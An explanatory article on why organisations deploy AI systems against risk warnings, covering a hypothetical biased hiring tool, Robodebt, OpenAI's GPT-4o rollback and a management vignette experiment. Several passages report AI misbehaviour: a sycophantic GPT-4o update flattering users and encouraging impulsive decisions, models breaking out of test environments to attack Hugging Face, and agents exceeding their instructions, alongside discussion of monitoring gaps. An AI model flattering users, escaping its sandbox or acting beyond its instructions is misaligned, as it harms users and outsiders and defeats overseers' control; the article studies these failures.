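# Why people deploy AI systems they have been warned are too risky

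## What does it mean to deploy an AI system against a warning?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen job applicants, sort benefit claims, answer customers and write software. Somebody usually checks such a system before it goes into use. Engineers run tests, lawyers give advice, and larger companies employ dedicated reviewers. Sometimes they report that the system is too risky, and the manager in charge approves it anyway.

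Deploying an AI system means putting it into use on real people or real work. This includes use inside the organisation that built it, which outsiders may never see. Similarly, the EU AI Act's definition of "putting into service", on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers both supply to a customer and a company's own use. The same article defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

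### One hiring tool and the people around it

For example, a software company might sell a tool that reads job applications and picks who gets an interview. Its engineers train the tool on past hiring records. A small internal review team tests it on old applications and finds that it passes 90% of the white applicants and 67% of the Black applicants. A manager reads the team's report and decides whether to release the tool to clients. One client, a supermarket chain, starts using it and sends a short email to the applicants it rejects.

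The two percentages come from Raghavan and Kim (2026), who use them to explain the "four-fifths rule", a rough test from American employment discrimination law. The test divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, and a result below 80% counts against the tool. Here, 67 divided by 90 is 74%. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares the rate for any race, sex or ethnic group with the rate for the group that has the highest.

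It is mostly the engineers and reviewers who know about the risk, but they know little about where the tool will be used. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several reasons why knowledge of the risk does not reach their clients. Developers may not disclose how they measured risk. Their clients may measure it differently, or may not recognise that their own use creates risks the developer never considered. The supermarket chain might raise the pass mark and widen the gap between the groups without noticing. The people harmed are often not users of the system. Rejected applicants never chose the tool, and many will not know that it exists.

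Before the engineers' system reaches those applicants, the manager at the software company and the client must both approve it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) refers to a "go/no-go decision" and calls for executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST says everyone involved has a "joint responsibility" to determine whether AI is the right tool in the first place. The two ideas are compatible in principle, since many people can contribute to a decision for which one executive is accountable. In practice, joint responsibility lets each person blame someone else. Psychologists use the term "diffusion of responsibility" for the way a person's sense of responsibility weakens when others share the decision.

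American courts have not settled who answers for such a tool either. In 2024 a federal court let a discrimination suit proceed against Workday, a large vendor of personnel software. The court held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software, which would make it an employer under anti-discrimination law (Bloomberg Government, *Workday Loses Bid to Toss Bias Claims Over AI Hiring Tools*, 2024). A judge let further claims proceed in June 2026. Workday calls the claims false and maintains that its tools do not make hiring decisions, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The reported claims concern bias in the software and include no ignored warning, so this is not an example of deploying a system against a warning, but it does show a vendor and its critics disagreeing about who makes the hiring decisions.

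### What counts as an override

A risk signal is any message to the decision-maker that a system may cause harm. Examples include the 74% in the reviewers' report, a lawyer's memo and a worried remark from an engineer. Some companies summarise their assessment of a system's risk as a single number or grade, called a risk score. A risk limit is the level of assessed risk above which an organisation forbids deployment. An override is a decision to deploy against a risk signal or a company rule.

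In an experiment reported in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making*, Domin and Klawitter (2025) asked people to imagine managing a company that builds AI systems for clients. The technology team reports that a system has a risk score of 25%, and company policy rules out any system above 20%. The company has already spent considerable time and money on the system, and it expects the client to benefit significantly. Anyone who lets the client use the system overrides both the score and the limit. Domin and Klawitter told participants only that the 25% represents "potential ethical risk", which could mean a probability of harm, a share of failed tests or something else.

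Limits outside experiments tend to be softer. The EU's code of practice for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, commits signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, add a safety margin for errors in their own testing, and proceed only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. They may estimate the risk with a grade such as "moderate" or "critical". For high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires testing against thresholds that the provider fixes beforehand, and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. That duty does not yet apply. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement on the EU Council's final vote, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Under both texts a company largely sets its own limit,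 so one that wants to launch a risky system without overriding the limit can try to set it higher.

Two other failures look like overrides from outside. In the first, the reviewers never compare the pass rates of Black and white applicants, so the company launches a discriminatory tool without knowing it. In the second, the reviewers find the 74% and put it on page 30 of their report, but the product team condenses the report to "testing complete, minor issues", and the manager approves the launch based on that summary. The company had the information, but the manager didn't override a warning because none reached them. More testing helps with the first failure and a direct line from reviewers to managers helps with the second, but neither does much about a manager who has read page 30 and launches anyway. Some cases fall in between, such as when a manager suspects bad news and asks for a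 one-page summary to avoid hearing it.

Not every launch after a warning is an override. NIST's framework names four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. If the engineers rework the tool and raise the ratio to 85% before the manager approves it, they have heeded the warning. Accepting a risk below the limit isn't an override either. A manager overrides the warning by accepting a risk above the limit, or by transferring it, for example through a contract that makes the supermarket chain liable. Such a contract changes who pays but doesn't reduce the risk to applicants.

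### Why a warning is not proof

An override can be the right decision, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a company reviews 100 systems, 10 of which would do serious harm. Its reviewers flag 90% of the harmful systems and 20% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The reviewers flag 27 systems, of which 9, or 33%, are harmful. The rest are false alarms, even though the reviewers catch nine out of ten harmful systems. Harmless systems outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging even a modest share of them produces more flags than catching most of the harmful ones. If 50 of the 100 systems were harmful, the same reviewers would flag 55 and be right about 45 of them, or 82%.

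A manager still has reason to heed the flags, even though only 33% of flagged systems are harmful. A flag raises the chance that a system is harmful from 10% to 33%, while the chance for a system that passes review is 1 in 73. The manager also cannot tell which 18 of the 27 flagged systems are false alarms. Suppose every launch brings a benefit of 1 and every harmful system also does damage of size H. Launching all 27 flagged systems then yields 27 − 9H, which is negative if the damage is more than three times the benefit of a launch. In that case, stopping all 27 is better than launching them all, although most would have done no harm. To override well, the manager then needs information the reviewers lacked, such as the result of a better test. Without it, an override may be a bad decision even if the system turns out to be harmless.

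The four-fifths rule has the same weakness as the invented reviewers. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* gives a model for computing how often the rule finds discrimination where there is none or misses it where it exists. Such errors can easily happen in a small trial, where one applicant can change the result. If the hiring tool passes 9 of 10 white applicants and 7 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio is 78% and the tool fails. If it had passed one more Black applicant, the ratio would be 89% and the tool would pass. Raghavan and Kim object to using the ratio as a measure of fairness in algorithms, partly because it is not a legal rule. A manager may well be right to call a failed four-fifths test inconclusive, but the same reasoning applies to a pass.

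### What the company pays and what everyone pays

False alarms are one reason an informed manager might override a warning. Another is that the company does not pay for all of the harm. Suppose that launching the hiring tool earns the company $10 million and carries a 5% chance of $400 million in harm, spread over applicants, clients and the company. The company would pay a fifth of that harm, or $80 million, through lawsuits, refunds and lost business. Its expected cost (the probability times the amount) is 5% of $80 million, or $4 million. The expected cost to society, including the company, is 5% of $400 million, or $20 million.

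Economists call the first figure the private cost and the second the social cost. The launch is worth $6 million to the company after its private cost, but it leaves society $10 million worse off, because $16 million of the expected harm falls on people outside the company. The company would refuse to launch only if the chance of harm were above 12.5% (10 divided by 80), whereas society would be better off without the launch if the chance were above 2.5% (10 divided by 400). Between those two figures, a manager who understands the risk but cares only about profit will override an accurate warning. A more precise risk score would not change that, but making the company pay for more of the harm could. If it had to pay for half, its expected cost would rise to $10 million and cancel its gain from the launch.

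The sum counts the company's earnings as the only benefit, which is often wrong. If the tool also saved its clients $15 million, the override would leave society $5 million better off overall, though not the rejected applicants. If the company took its $10 million from a rival whose tool was safer and worked just as well, society would lose more than the sum shows.

The one-fifth share is also invented, but there is reason to think that companies avoid paying part of the cost when they use AI in hiring. More than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, according to surveys cited by Insurance Journal, yet applicants have brought few lawsuits. Experts suggest that many applicants do not know when an employer uses the software, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

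The manager's incentives also differ from the company's. The manager gets credit at launch, and keeps it in the 19 launches out of 20 where the harm never happens. When the harm does happen, it may take years to surface, and the manager may have changed jobs by then. The engineers, reviewers and client also share the blame. A manager who refuses to launch has only a missed target to show for it, because nobody can point to a harm that did not occur. But someone who expects a single failure to end their career may block launches that would have been good for the company and for society.

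Reports from people in these jobs fit the first picture better. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers who work with generative AI, found that they faced uncertainty, diffused responsibility and misaligned incentives. Many made sure existing policies were followed rather than acting as the main judges of what was ethical. On the reviewers' side, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes AI ethics workers in companies that put the product and its performance metrics first. These workers lacked formal power, so they had to rely on personal influence, and they often took high personal risks when they pressed a concern.

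### How anyone can study this

Both of those studies rest largely on interviews, which are good at revealing pressures that an outsider would not think to ask about but provide weak evidence about causes and frequency. People who agree to talk may differ from those who decline, and few managers will volunteer that they ignored a warning to get a bonus.

In vignette experiments, researchers test what causes a decision by giving people randomly varied versions of a short scenario and asking what they would do. Domin and Klawitter recruited 1,100 people with management experience through an online platform, paid them $2 each and analysed 955 responses. In the main comparison, some participants read that a system had "too much ethical risk" and others read the version with the 25% score and the 20% limit. Because the versions were assigned at random, a difference in the answers should come from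 the wording. But the participants only rated how likely they were to approve an imaginary system, on a scale from 1 to 10. They had no superior waiting for the launch and no colleagues who had spent a year on the product, and no applicant stood to lose anything.

Researchers can raise the stakes a little by tying payment to the answers. *The Unintended Effects of Ethical Decision Aids in Organizations* (Wagner, Baader and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments on questions that companies ask employees to consider before a hard decision, for example whether the firm's reputation would suffer if the decision became public. Laboratory games go further and remove the imaginary manager. Participants choose between options that pay them real money and may cost a stranger real money, so researchers observe what people do rather than what they predict they would do. But the games are less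 realistic in other ways, because the sums are small, the strangers are anonymous, and a choice that takes a minute stands in for one that takes a company months.

By contrast, courts, parliaments, regulators and journalists who investigate real cases can obtain emails and test reports and establish who received which warning and when. This lets them distinguish a warning that was overridden from one that never reached the people deciding. But they cannot rerun the decision with one thing changed. An inquiry is also far more likely to open after one of the 9 harmful systems in the table than after one of the 18 harmless ones, so readers cannot work out what share of overrides end badly from even a long list of inquiries.

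## When have organisations deployed a system after being warned?

### Robodebt: legal advice that never reached Cabinet

The fullest public record of an overridden warning about an automated system concerns Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to find and recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software applied a fixed rule to tax records, with no machine learning, and lawyers had warned about that rule before the scheme began. In 2022 a newly elected government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, and its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

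People on income support had to report their earnings each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, wanted to find those who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, describes the method. DHS took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS asked the person to prove that their report was right, and demanded repayment if they couldn't.

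Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Their annual income of $26,000 averages to $1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as if they hid $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits. They need old payslips to show they did nothing wrong. The scheme started in 2015 and reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some payslips were about five years old.

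The warning about robodebt came from the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DSS sought legal advice in late 2014 and learned that averaging income in this way "did not accord with legislation", according to *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services sent a memo about the proposal to Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services. *Justice for Robodebt* quotes the memo, which passed on DSS's view that "legislative change would also be needed". The memo also estimated savings of $1.2 billion, which were the main reason for ignoring the warning.

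Morrison authorised DHS to develop the proposal further with DSS. Officials then rewrote it, and the version that went to Cabinet's spending review committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. It was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio. The committee approved it on 25 March 2015, less than five weeks after Morrison's authorisation. The Royal Commission found that the omissions were "apt to mislead Cabinet", and that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had been central to the wording. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading DSS officers while the two departments prepared the submission.

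The legal warning had not reached ministers who knew only the final document, so they didn't override it. But the Royal Commission found that Morrison knew averaging was the basis of the new approach and knew DSS had said the law would have to change. In a finding quoted by the blog North Coast Voices, it rejected as untrue his evidence that he had been told averaging was an established practice. At the hearings, Holmes asked why he had been content to see the legal problem disappear from the paperwork. He replied that he was satisfied the department had done its job and that he had great respect for its professionalism, according to the transcript quoted by the same blog. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, which applied a different test, concluded in 2026 that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

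DHS and DSS had another chance to stop the scheme when, by the end of 2016, it faced public criticism for inaccurate debts and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, opened an inquiry, and in January 2017 DHS paused the scheme to improve it. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, met the Ombudsman's staff that month and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman later received that advice along with new advice from 2017, which the Royal Commission judged to be incorrect and the product of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Officials also falsely told the Ombudsman that the scheme had changed since 2014 and that the earlier objection therefore no longer applied. The Royal Commission found that Wilson knew this was false. In April the Ombudsman concluded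 that the scheme complied with the law, and DHS kept running it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it also classed as corrupt conduct.

The scheme lasted until September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. DSS had received much the same objection almost five years earlier. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary released by Australia's financial regulator, reports that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised through averaging, and that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised. The Australian Government's *Government Response*, the next government's official reply to the Royal Commission, states that Robodebt "was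 not an innocent mistake". It also attributes the scheme to three earlier prime ministers from the rival party, so it is not really the organisation's own defence.

Holmes pointed to savings as the reason officials went to such lengths. In her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she remarked on how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal, how rushed it was, and how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found that the legal teams of both departments did not uniformly behave like independent professionals, according to *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023).

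Several of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) aim to keep warnings with the proposals they concern. The *Report* recommends that departments include any legal advice about whether a proposal needs new legislation in every version they circulate to other agencies or ministers. It also recommends that lawyers who leave advice in draft finish it within three months, or that someone record why they haven't. Rules like these would have put the 2014 advice in front of the Cabinet committee. They would do less to stop a minister or official who has read the advice and wants the savings anyway, although more colleagues would know about the advice.

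### GPT-4o: good test results and a feeling that something was off

The lawyers who advised DSS gave a definite answer to a legal question, but the staff who tested an update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had much less evidence on which to base a judgement. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published at the start of May, explains why.

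Sycophancy in a chatbot means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI's updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health.

Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts OpenAI asks to talk to each new model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't call it sycophancy. Staff had discussed sycophancy before, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive response from users.

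OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good.

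A trial that measures whether users like a model is bad at detecting sycophancy, because users tend to like flattery. That makes the user trial a weak reason to overrule the testers on this fault, even though many users are usually a better guide than a few employees. Suppose that 10 in every 100 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that 80% of the sound updates and 90% of the sycophantic ones pass a user trial. Then 72 sound updates and 9 sycophantic ones pass, so an update that passes has an 11% chance of being sycophantic, slightly higher than the 10% chance before the trial.

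Suppose that testers say something feels off about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, whatever the trial found. Among the updates that passed, they would flag on average 5.4 of the 9 sycophantic ones and 14.4 of the 72 sound ones, so a flagged update would have a 27% chance of being sycophantic. These figures are invented, but they show how a vague remark can be more informative than a large trial. Nearly three in four flagged updates would still be sound, so a manager who launched one despite the warning would usually see no harm from it.

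OpenAI could have asked the testers what exactly felt off, or spent a few days writing a test for it, without cancelling the launch. Either would have been a small effort compared with dealing with what followed. Still, the company could undo this launch in about a day, whereas Australia took years to reverse Robodebt.

The case is a borderline example of an override, because "slightly off" barely counts as a warning that a system may cause harm, and OpenAI reports no rule that forbade the launch. OpenAI also wrote the account itself, within days of an embarrassing failure, and no outsider has published the testers' original comments. But the company admitted a mistake that few outsiders would otherwise have known about, when it could have protected itself by saying that nobody had noticed anything.

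### OpenAI's testing warnings in 2026

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The tests were supposed to gauge how advanced the models were and to help secure them. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations.

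OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He also said that OpenAI had slowed some of its development and recognised that it needed to improve its security faster. His comments appear in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's version of the article. These comments do not address what the executives told the two employees.

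The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, so this is better evidence than an employee's memory. But the employees are anonymous, the reader sees only what the reporters chose to describe, and the executives may have had reasons beyond the one line about the schedule. For example, they may have thought the existing monitoring covered the riskiest tests.

OpenAI's later statements suggest that they did think something like this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published after the attack, explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every test and training run in which models could use tools. It has since made monitoring compulsory for all training and evaluation with tools above a certain level of capability. OpenAI doesn't mention the two employees there,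 but it concedes that there was a gap of the kind they described. It is unknown whether closing the gap earlier would have prevented the attack, since better monitoring might have caught the models in time or only recorded what they did.

More monitoring would also have required more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The employees may have wanted much less monitoring than that, but an executive who agreed with them would probably still have had to accept slower or more expensive tests to avoid an accident that might never happen.

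The executives went ahead with tests that were not meant to affect anyone outside OpenAI, so by the usual definition the company had not yet deployed the models. The case still belongs here because the reported reason for continuing was a release date and the tests harmed outsiders anyway. As models become able to act on other people's computers, companies can no longer assume that the risk begins at launch.

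AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The report begins with a recording device OpenAI found in an executive conference room. It suggests that security complaints were not new at the company, but gives little information about how executives handled this particular complaint.

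### Warnings that did stop something

OpenAI has also slowed down in response to evidence of risk, sometimes at considerable cost. In August 2026 it paused some of its training while preparing a model called Astra. At about the same time, it was deciding whether Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its internal safety rules. It is unclear from the company's own dates whether the rating caused the pause.

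| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level for Astra, and that it was pausing Astra work that fell short of stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that it now believed Astra was "Critical" |
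| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Announced a delay to its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The firm rating came four days after OpenAI restarted the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra. The company's statement of 18 August cites both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The possible rating did clearly cause the narrower pause of 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reached its conclusion only the night before. An unfinished assessment was therefore enough to stop some work within about a day, although the longest delays followed an actual accident.

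OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. This is some evidence that it was not acting only for appearances, although outsiders could not check any figure it gave for them. Releasing Astra at the "Critical" level was not necessarily an override, because the company's rules allow such a model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. But OpenAI also decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

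OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of a company heeding a warning. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company held the model back because its own researchers had voiced concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that this version had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Customers want persistence, so the delay withheld a more capable product from them.

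It is hard to know how much the researchers' concerns contributed to the delay. A week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. The company's president was due at a White House event on AI the next day, and the New York Times published its article about the ignored emails that same day. The researchers' concerns may have been stronger than those the two employees raised months before, or they may have been much the same, but raised when a delay had become easier to defend than a launch.

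### Why organisations drop AI systems

OpenAI's decisions are unusually visible, and most companies never announce cancelled projects. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked more broadly at why organisations decide not to build an AI system, or stop building or using one. They identified six groups of reasons from academic papers, journalism and industry reports: ethical concerns, pressure from people affected or involved, technical difficulties in development, the organisation's own priorities, lack of resources, and legal problems.

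Some of the reasons for abandoning an AI system have little to do with harm. A team may not be able to collect the data it needs, or may find that its model isn't accurate enough. Customers may not want the product, a senior sponsor may lose interest, or the system may cost too much to maintain. Chappidi and Singh conclude from their cases that organisations often abandon AI for reasons other than ethics, whereas researchers who study responsible AI tend to emphasise ethical risks.

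When an organisation cancels a system after a warning, the warning may not be the reason. Suppose the company with the biased hiring tool cancels it a month after its reviewers report the 74%. The reviewers might take this as a success, but perhaps two large clients had just pulled out. If that was why the company cancelled the tool, the same report about a more popular one would have changed nothing. A company can also cancel a product because of a warning but publicly cite "strategic reasons" because it is afraid of being sued. Chappidi and Singh point out that reasons often overlap, and that an organisation may take a concern seriously only once employees, users or activists apply pressure.

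Chappidi and Singh also looked for real cases in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 described a response such as a suspension or withdrawal. They excluded 52 of these, for example because the organisation had only updated the system or had later brought it back. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases, or 85%, the organisation abandoned the system after deployment. Another 5% of the systems were abandoned as proposals, and 5% during a pilot.

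These figures can't show how often companies stop a system before launch, because the database depends on publicly available reports, and journalists rarely hear about a system that nobody has used. The same problem limits what anyone can learn from the Robodebt and OpenAI cases.

### The cases nobody hears about

Public cases may be badly misleading, as the earlier example of 27 flagged systems, 9 of them harmful, can show. Suppose that managers heed 15 of the flags and override the other 12, and that 4 of those 12 systems turn out to be harmful. The public hears about 3 of the 4 harmful launches and 1 of the heeded warnings, which the company announces in a press release. It hears nothing about the 8 harmless launches, because there is nothing to report.

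| | What happened | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Warning heeded | 15 | 1 |
| Warning overridden, no harm | 8 | 0 |
| Warning overridden, harm | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 4 |

Managers overrode 12 of the 27 warnings, or 44%, and a third of those overrides caused harm. The four newspaper stories are true, but someone who read only those would think that managers overrode three out of four warnings and that every override ended badly.

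A longer list of such stories would be just as lopsided. The error can also make companies look better, because a firm that wants to seem careful can publicise the launches it delayed and keep quiet about the warnings it overrode, as long as no visible harm follows. OpenAI announced its pauses itself, while a newspaper revealed the two employees' emails.

The cases that become public can mislead in another way, because people read the old warnings knowing what happened next. In a well-known experiment on this hindsight bias, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending judged it to have been more likely than those who didn't, and they also judged different facts in the account to be important. Someone who reads the GPT-4o testers' comments after the withdrawal may do the same, and OpenAI itself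 later wrote that the testers were "hinting at something important". Before the launch, their comments were a few lines about tone among many good results.

Finding an accurate warning after a disaster doesn't show that it stood out at the time. Imagine that the staff of a large company raise 200 separate concerns in a year, each with a 1% chance of coming true. If the concerns are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one comes true. If one does, investigators will search the company's emails and find a message that predicted exactly what went wrong. It will look damning, but the manager who received it also received 199 others that looked much like it and came to nothing. This doesn't excuse a manager who made no effort to sort them, because some concerns are easy to check and some involve so much possible damage that a 1% chance is too high.

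A warning is better evidence if it was specific, was written down before the outcome, and can be judged without knowing the outcome. The Robodebt advice is good evidence by these criteria. It stated in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and a lawyer could have checked that at the time. The emails about OpenAI's tests were also written before the attack and identified a particular weakness, but outsiders don't know how many other urgent emails the executives had, or how many of those were wrong. The GPT-4o testers' remarks are the weakest evidence, because they were vague and are known only from a summary written after the failure.

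Evidence from before an accident can also come from outside the company. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) writes that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led Epoch AI, the research group he writes for, to expect that the leading models could carry out an attack of this kind. That weakens any claim that the attack was unimaginable. But knowing that a model could break out does not mean knowing that it would do so in a particular test, with the safeguards OpenAI had in place.

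Hindsight makes it particularly difficult to judge what individuals knew. The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people for further investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then reviewed thousands of documents, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and found that two of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct. The two bodies were answering different questions, so both could be right. The result still means that even investigators with legal powers and years of emails can establish that a warning existed more easily than how a particular person understood it.

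Researchers could avoid some of these problems by recording warnings and decisions before anyone knows the outcome, but companies have little reason to let them. Chappidi and Singh instead surveyed people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. They asked about projects that respondents' organisations had dropped, including those that never reached the public, and projects that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Answers were anonymous, which should make it easier to disclose cases where a warning was overridden and no scandal followed. However, the researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks, and respondents who had argued unsuccessfully against a system may not judge fairly whether it should have gone ahead.

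## What do managers do when told that a system is too risky?

Chappidi and Singh's survey relies on people's memories of their own projects, each of which came with a different warning. Domin and Klawitter's vignette experiment avoids both problems because every participant judged the same imaginary launch. It is also the most direct experiment on what managers do when their own technology team reports that an AI system is too risky.

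### One warning in words, one in numbers

In both versions of the scenario, the company has already spent considerable time and money on a system that should benefit the client, but the company's rules forbid its use. One group read only that the system had "too much ethical risk" and that clients should not use any system like that. The other group read the version with the 25% score and the 20% limit.

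Neither group learned what the system did. Participants then rated how likely they were to let the client use it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

Domin and Klawitter tested the texts on 31 business students and late-career graduates, who found them clear. They then recruited 1,100 people online and removed 145 who failed a check on whether they had noticed a key detail. About 62% of the remaining 955 were men, and about 90% came from the Americas, Europe or Africa. The participants had management experience but may never have approved an AI system.

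### How much the score changed

The average answer was 4.65 in the group without a score and 3.87 in the group with one. This gap of 0.78 points is too large to be explained by chance differences between the groups. The published figures are compatible with a true gap of about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Whether 0.78 points is a lot depends on how much people's answers vary anyway. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, was 2.73 in the group without a score and 2.62 in the group with one, or about 2.66 for the two combined. The effect is therefore about 0.29 standard deviations (0.78 / 2.66). By the usual convention in psychology, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

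If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw no score would be the more willing of the two about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the score had made no difference. The score accounts for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Two managers who read the same text could easily differ by much more than the two group averages do.

Both groups' average ratings were below 5.5, the midpoint of the 1-to-10 scale, so "somewhat unlikely" to approve the system would be a more accurate description than Domin and Klawitter's "somewhat likely." Neither group was firmly opposed, even though the company's own rules had already settled the question.

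An average also can't show how many people would have gone ahead. Domin and Klawitter didn't ask for a yes or no, and they don't report how many people chose each number. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 38% of the group without a score and 27% of the group with one would be above the midpoint. These estimates are rough, because nobody could answer below 1 and many people may have chosen 1, but they suggest that a sizeable minority in each group leaned towards an override.

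Domin and Klawitter treat approval as the unethical choice because it breaks the company's rule. The text doesn't mention any victims or specific harm, so participants had little besides the rule to weigh against the client's benefit. The experiment may therefore measure respect for a company limit more than concern about the people a system could hurt.

### What the system was for, and what was wrong with it

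After the first question, everyone read about another system, this time with a score of 25% and a limit of 20%. Domin and Klawitter randomly varied what the system did. Some participants read that it screened university applications, some job applications and some claims for government benefits. The rest read nothing about its purpose.

The type of use made no statistically significant difference. The averages were 3.79 for universities, 3.74 for jobs, 3.34 for benefits and 3.72 where the text gave no purpose. If the use had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up by chance 22% of the time.

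Managers may still consider what a system is for. Allowing for chance, the true gap between the benefits system and the one with no stated purpose could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8 points, which would be as large as the effect of the score. All three systems also did much the same job of sorting applications from people who wanted something. A manager might well treat a hiring tool differently from a program that schedules deliveries.

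Participants became less willing to approve the system when they learned what the problem was. Each of five follow-up questions named one ethical concern about the system, and participants again said how likely they were to approve it. The table shows averages across the different uses, weighted by the number of people who read about each.

| Concern named in the question | Average willingness (1 to 10) |
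|---|---|
| None | 3.65 |
| Transparency and explainability | 3.45 |
| Human accountability | 3.25 |
| Impact on people and planet | 2.89 |
| Security and privacy | 2.72 |
| Human rights and fairness | 2.66 |

Willingness fell by about one point when the concern was human rights and fairness, more than the 0.78-point difference between the original groups. The reviewers of the hiring tool in the earlier example might conclude that they should write "this tool may discriminate against Black applicants" instead of sending a number. The average was 2.82 for a job-screening system with a fairness concern, the experiment's closest match to the hiring tool.

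No firm conclusion is possible because everyone answered the general question before the specific ones. By then they had rated two risky systems, and each specific question began with a description of a problem. Some may have lowered their answers because they thought they were expected to. Others may have grown more cautious the longer they thought about it.

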